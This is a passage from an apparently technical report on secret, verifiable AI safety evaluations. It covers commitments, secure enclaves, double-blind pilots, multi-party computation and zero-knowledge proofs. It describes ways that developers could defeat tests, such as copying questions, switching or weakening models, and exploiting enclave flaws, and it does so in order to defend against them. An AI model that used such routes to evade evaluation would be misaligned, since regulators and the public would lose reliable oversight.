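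More auditors also mean more people who could leak the test. If each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten auditors and 39% with fifty. Giving each auditor only some of the tasks limits the damage. But a single break-in at a host could expose everything it holds. If NIST's programme grows to hundreds of tests, it will be an attractive target, and storing the datasets separately would be safer.

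### Whether outside findings change anything

The public can't inspect a secret test, so it has to trust the auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Planted errors and later release of the test give the public some evidence of whether an auditor is careful, but even a careful audit is of little use if nobody acts on the findings.

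The best evidence on this is discouraging. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Stephen Casper and colleagues identified 1,120 findings about frontier models in these reports. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

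Of those findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public statement in which the company described a specific and proportionate remedy, such as a new safeguard, and attributed it to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 (86%). They documented some influence on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

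Judging by these figures, outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has responded to a finding. Companies didn't necessarily ignore 86% of the findings, since a company may fix a problem without announcing it or without crediting the evaluator. It may also fix problems found in confidential testing before anyone publishes a report, and those fixes wouldn't appear in the study.

The result is a reason not to rely on auditor-only access alone. If companies seldom document a response to published findings, they have even less reason to document one when only an auditor and a regulator know about the finding. But the result doesn't support publishing test questions, since these findings were already public and companies documented no response to most of them. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal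 procedures for response, repair and follow-up could make companies act more consistently.

Auditors of secret tests need such a procedure too, because an evaluator can ignore a faulty answer key just as a developer can ignore a dangerous model. The evaluator could have 30 days to correct each fault or explain in confidence why it disagrees. It would then publish the number of faults corrected and the change in every model's score, and the auditor would confirm both. If a corrected score crossed the threshold, the regulator would have to reopen its decision about that model.

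## Testing without either side revealing its secrets

Auditors can check the questions in a secret test, but somebody still has to run the test on a model. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record the questions. If it runs on the evaluator's computers, the evaluator can copy the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. It arises when

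private(developer) ∩ required(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and private(evaluator) ∩ required(developer) ≠ ∅

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

The evaluator needs access to the model, which the developer guards. The developer wants to be sure that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and doesn't misuse that access. A model can answer questions that its developer never reads, but the easiest way for the developer to check on the evaluator is to watch what it does, which reveals the questions.

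Evaluators usually rely on a promise, as ARC Prize and METR do. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, has a private set of tasks. It requires whoever runs the model to agree not to keep those tasks or train on them, and does not allow testing without an adequate guarantee.

Four techniques can replace part of such a promise:

| Technique | Are the questions hidden from the developer? | Is the model hidden from the evaluator? | What it proves | What people must still trust |
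|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Until the evaluator reveals them | Until the developer reveals it | A file has not changed | The mathematics of the code |
| Secure hardware | Yes | Yes | Particular software ran on particular files | The chip maker, the software and often the cloud company |
| Computation on encrypted data | Yes | The weights, but often not the architecture | Usually nothing about which model the developer used | Both sides following the procedure |
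| Zero-knowledge proof | Not normally | Yes | A particular model gave a particular answer | The mathematics and the proof software |

### Commitments

An evaluator can use a hash function to fix a threshold, such as 60%, before a test without revealing it. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same code.

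Publishing the code for "60" would not hide the threshold, because a developer could compute the codes for every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The answer to a multiple-choice question would take only four tries. The evaluator therefore adds a long random number r and publishes

c = H(60, r)

where H is the hash function. If r has 128 binary digits, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ random numbers to try for each possible threshold. After the test, the evaluator reveals both 60 and r, and anyone can recompute c. The evaluator can't claim that the threshold was 70, because it would need to find another random number that gives the same code.

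*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares a commitment to a locked box whose contents can't change. It proposes a random check like the one in the escrow procedure. An auditor picks questions at random, and the evaluator opens only those. If the auditor picks 100, a test with more than 5% faulty questions has less than a 1% chance of passing.

A dishonest evaluator could still publish several commitments and later open whichever suits it, so each test needs a single commitment in a dated public register. Rajore and colleagues point out that somebody also has to prove that the model took the committed test. Secure hardware makes this fairly simple.

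### Secure hardware

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed-off part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. A test in an enclave works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. It also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine signature.
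2. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the software inside and signs it. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check that the hash matches the software they agreed on. The developer then sends its model and the evaluator sends its questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

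The hash is useful only if people know which software it stands for. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash.

Secure mode can add very little computing time. Rajore and colleagues ran Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on an Nvidia H100, a chip designed for AI. Each test item took 0.0530 seconds normally and 0.0535 seconds in secure mode, an increase of about 1%. For BERT, a much smaller model, the increase was 18%.

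An enclave without such a chip is far slower. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used Amazon enclaves that could run only on ordinary processors. They tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, giving it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
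| Tokens (word pieces) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the figure for the ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about 5 times with graphics chips that support enclaves.

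The difference in accuracy is more worrying for safety tests. The model was compressed to fit the enclave but not to run on the graphics chip, which probably explains much of the 7.5-point gap. If a dangerous-capability test had a threshold of 55%, the full model would have scored above it and the compressed copy below it, even if nobody cheated.

### The Gemini pilots of 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, software that lets organisations compute on data they don't show each other. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used it to trial a test in an enclave. The model was GPT-2, which was public, and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked revealing a secret.

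On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced pilots in which both sides had real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists the partners as OpenMined, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models.

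AVERI tested it with prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, an MLCommons safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

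*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the method handles secret code. The developer may not want to show how its model runs, and the evaluator may not want to show how it grades. But hidden code could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. Each side may therefore black out parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Each side then reviews what it can see, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve.

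Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the AVERI pilot did not fully meet this standard. Gemini depends on Google's own functions as well as open-source ones, and replacing Google's would have taken too much engineering. As a result, some of the code was neither inspected nor on the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also can't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

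Google therefore developed the model and provided both the cloud and part of the verification. The pilot still protects well against accidental contamination, because the prompts no longer pass through the developer's ordinary systems. It protects less well against a developer determined to cheat. A stronger trial would use another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

The technical report gives no test scores, running time or cost. Its figure of less than 5% extra computing comes from a 2023 Nvidia article. According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

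MedPerf, another MLCommons project, is a similar system for testing medical AI. It now runs in Google's secure environment and tests models on patient data without exposing the data or the models' code, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*.

The US government is at an earlier stage. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), a March 27 notice, announces joint research on evaluations in which data, models or benchmarks stay confidential. The research is meant to meet the security needs of AI developers and data owners, but OpenMined is the only partner in the agreement, and the notice doesn't describe a pilot.

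### How enclaves fail

Anyone who extracts a chip's secret number, or misuses the manufacturer's certification keys, can forge attestations. Researchers have also found ways to infer or corrupt what happens inside enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that readers can rely on whichever maker they trust. But this makes the secrets less safe, because breaking any one enclave is enough to leak the model or the questions.

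Mistakes in the surrounding software are another danger. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists 28 issues in an enclave system that WhatsApp built for AI features. Eight were serious enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy protections. In one case, the system loaded settings after the chip had computed its hash, so an insider could have used them to add malicious code without changing the attestation. An AI evaluator should therefore have specialists attack the whole system before trusting it with a valuable test.

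### Computation on encrypted data

The developer and the evaluator can also use mathematics to compute on data that neither can read, so they don't have to rely on a chip maker. In secure multi-party computation, each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking shares.

Suppose the evaluator has the number 7, the developer has 5, and they want to add them on a circle from 0 to 99, where 100 becomes 0. The evaluator splits 7 into two shares, 31 and 76, which add up to 107, or 7 on the circle. The developer splits 5 into 88 and 17. Each side keeps one share of its own number and sends the other share to the other side. The evaluator now holds 31 and 88, which add up to 119, or 19 on the circle, and the developer holds 76 and 17, which add up to 93. Together, these totals make 112, or 12 on the circle, which is the sum of 7 and 5. In this example, each side could subtract its own number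 from the result to find the other's, but the score on a long test reveals far less about a model.

Multiplication is harder, because the two sides must exchange more messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each word. This makes data traffic the main cost. Rajore and colleagues tested Llama 2 on 5,153 items this way:

| | Time per item | Time for the whole test | Data sent |
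|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted host, no encryption | 0.053 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Secure hardware | 0.054 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

The totals assume the test runs one item at a time. An evaluator could wait 17.6 hours for an important result, but each item needed about 39 GB of traffic, and a model a hundred times larger would need far more.

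The fastest versions also assume that both sides follow the procedure honestly, and both must know the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret. The encryption does not stop a developer from entering a weaker model than the one it sells.

Fully homomorphic encryption requires less communication between the two sides. The evaluator encrypts a question, the developer's computer runs the model on the encrypted question, and only the evaluator can decrypt the answer. Researchers have applied both methods to language models, but *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both add substantial overhead. Because of this overhead, the methods currently suit small models and short tests.

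### Proofs that a model earned its score

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an AI test, the developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, then runs the model on the questions and computes a proof that those weights produced the answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a further proof can combine the graded answers into a score.

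A zero-knowledge proof of test results protects the developer's secrets much better than the evaluator's, because whoever computes the proof needs both the model and the questions. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests publishing only a hash of a private benchmark. That would hide the questions from the public and show that several models took the same test, but a developer that computes its own proof would still see the questions.

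The method therefore suits a test that the evaluator is about to retire. The developer commits to its model, the evaluator hands over the questions, and the developer returns a score with a proof. Because it committed first, it can't retrain that model or invent a better score.

Proofs used to be impractical for large models, and some still are. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports an average of 526 seconds to prove a 16-token computation by GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, on ordinary processors. Newer systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for an older system called zkLLM, while Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a new one and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve:

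| System | Model | Time to compute a proof | Size of proof | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Proving the answers to a 200-task test, with 4,096 tokens per task, would cost about $13 and take five hours on one graphics chip. Sable is meant for open-weight models, because repeated proofs would gradually reveal secret weights.

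FlashProve hides the weights of a much larger model, but by default each proof covers only the next token after a passage. An optional setting covers every token of an answer, but to a looser standard. It also can't show that an answer is complete, since an answer that has been cut short still passes as valid.

Both systems prove the computations of a model converted to whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary AI arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. Its versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. That is close enough for most purposes, but not when a model scores near a threshold.

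Other researchers save time by proving only a random part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for models as large as a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, though the result for that model comes from a single run. Sampling can miss cheating. If a developer alters one of a model's 80 layers and the proof covers eight chosen at random, the chance of catching the change is 10%.

### Faulty tests, switched models and long tasks

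A valid attestation or proof can confirm that a model scored 62%, but the score is still wrong if the answer key is wrong. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a 2026 forum post, states more generally that secure hardware guarantees that the agreed procedure runs, whatever that procedure is. Rajore and colleagues suggest running an auditor's checking program inside the enclave and releasing only its verdict. The program could find blank answers or duplicate questions, but an expert still has to check the answer key.

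An enclave can also make a score harder to appeal. If it releases only the total and then erases everything, nobody can regrade the answers. The parties could have it encrypt the transcripts for an auditor before it shuts down, and the escrow procedure could use those transcripts too.

A developer could honestly test one model and then sell customers another. To prevent this, Schnabl and colleagues' design uses a second enclave to serve the model to customers. This enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the published test record and does not run the model if they differ. Each customer can then get a signed statement that links the answer they receive to the tested model and its score.

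Matching hashes doesn't work for many dangerous-capability tests because the tested model is deliberately different from the public one. Bucknall and colleagues explain that evaluators often need a version without safeguards to find out the most a model can do. Schnabl and colleagues' system can attest that an enclave made a compressed model from a particular original, and they say it could attest to further training in the same way. A developer could use it to show that the public model is the tested one plus safeguards, but it would have to train the model on those safeguards inside an enclave.

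Keeping the test secret also doesn't stop a developer from making its model worse at virology in general beforehand. Evaluators may detect this more easily if they can study the model's internal activity as well as its answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes an enclave that would let them study this activity without giving them the weights, and would limit how much information leaves the enclave.

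Some tests are harder to run privately than others. A list of questions needs only a model and a grading program, while an AI agent may work for hours, run other software and search the web. An enclave protects secrets by blocking outgoing messages, which rules out web searches. Zero-knowledge proofs also take longer to produce as tasks get longer. Solberg's system took 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens, but 398 seconds for a single text with the same total length.

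Model size is another obstacle. The AVERI pilot used a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues leave secure multi-chip clusters to future work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

For some agent tests, an evaluator could put copies of the necessary websites and programs inside the enclave so that the agent doesn't have to contact anything outside it. But each copy adds software that both sides must review, and review is already the slowest part of testing even when a model is only given a simple list of prompts.
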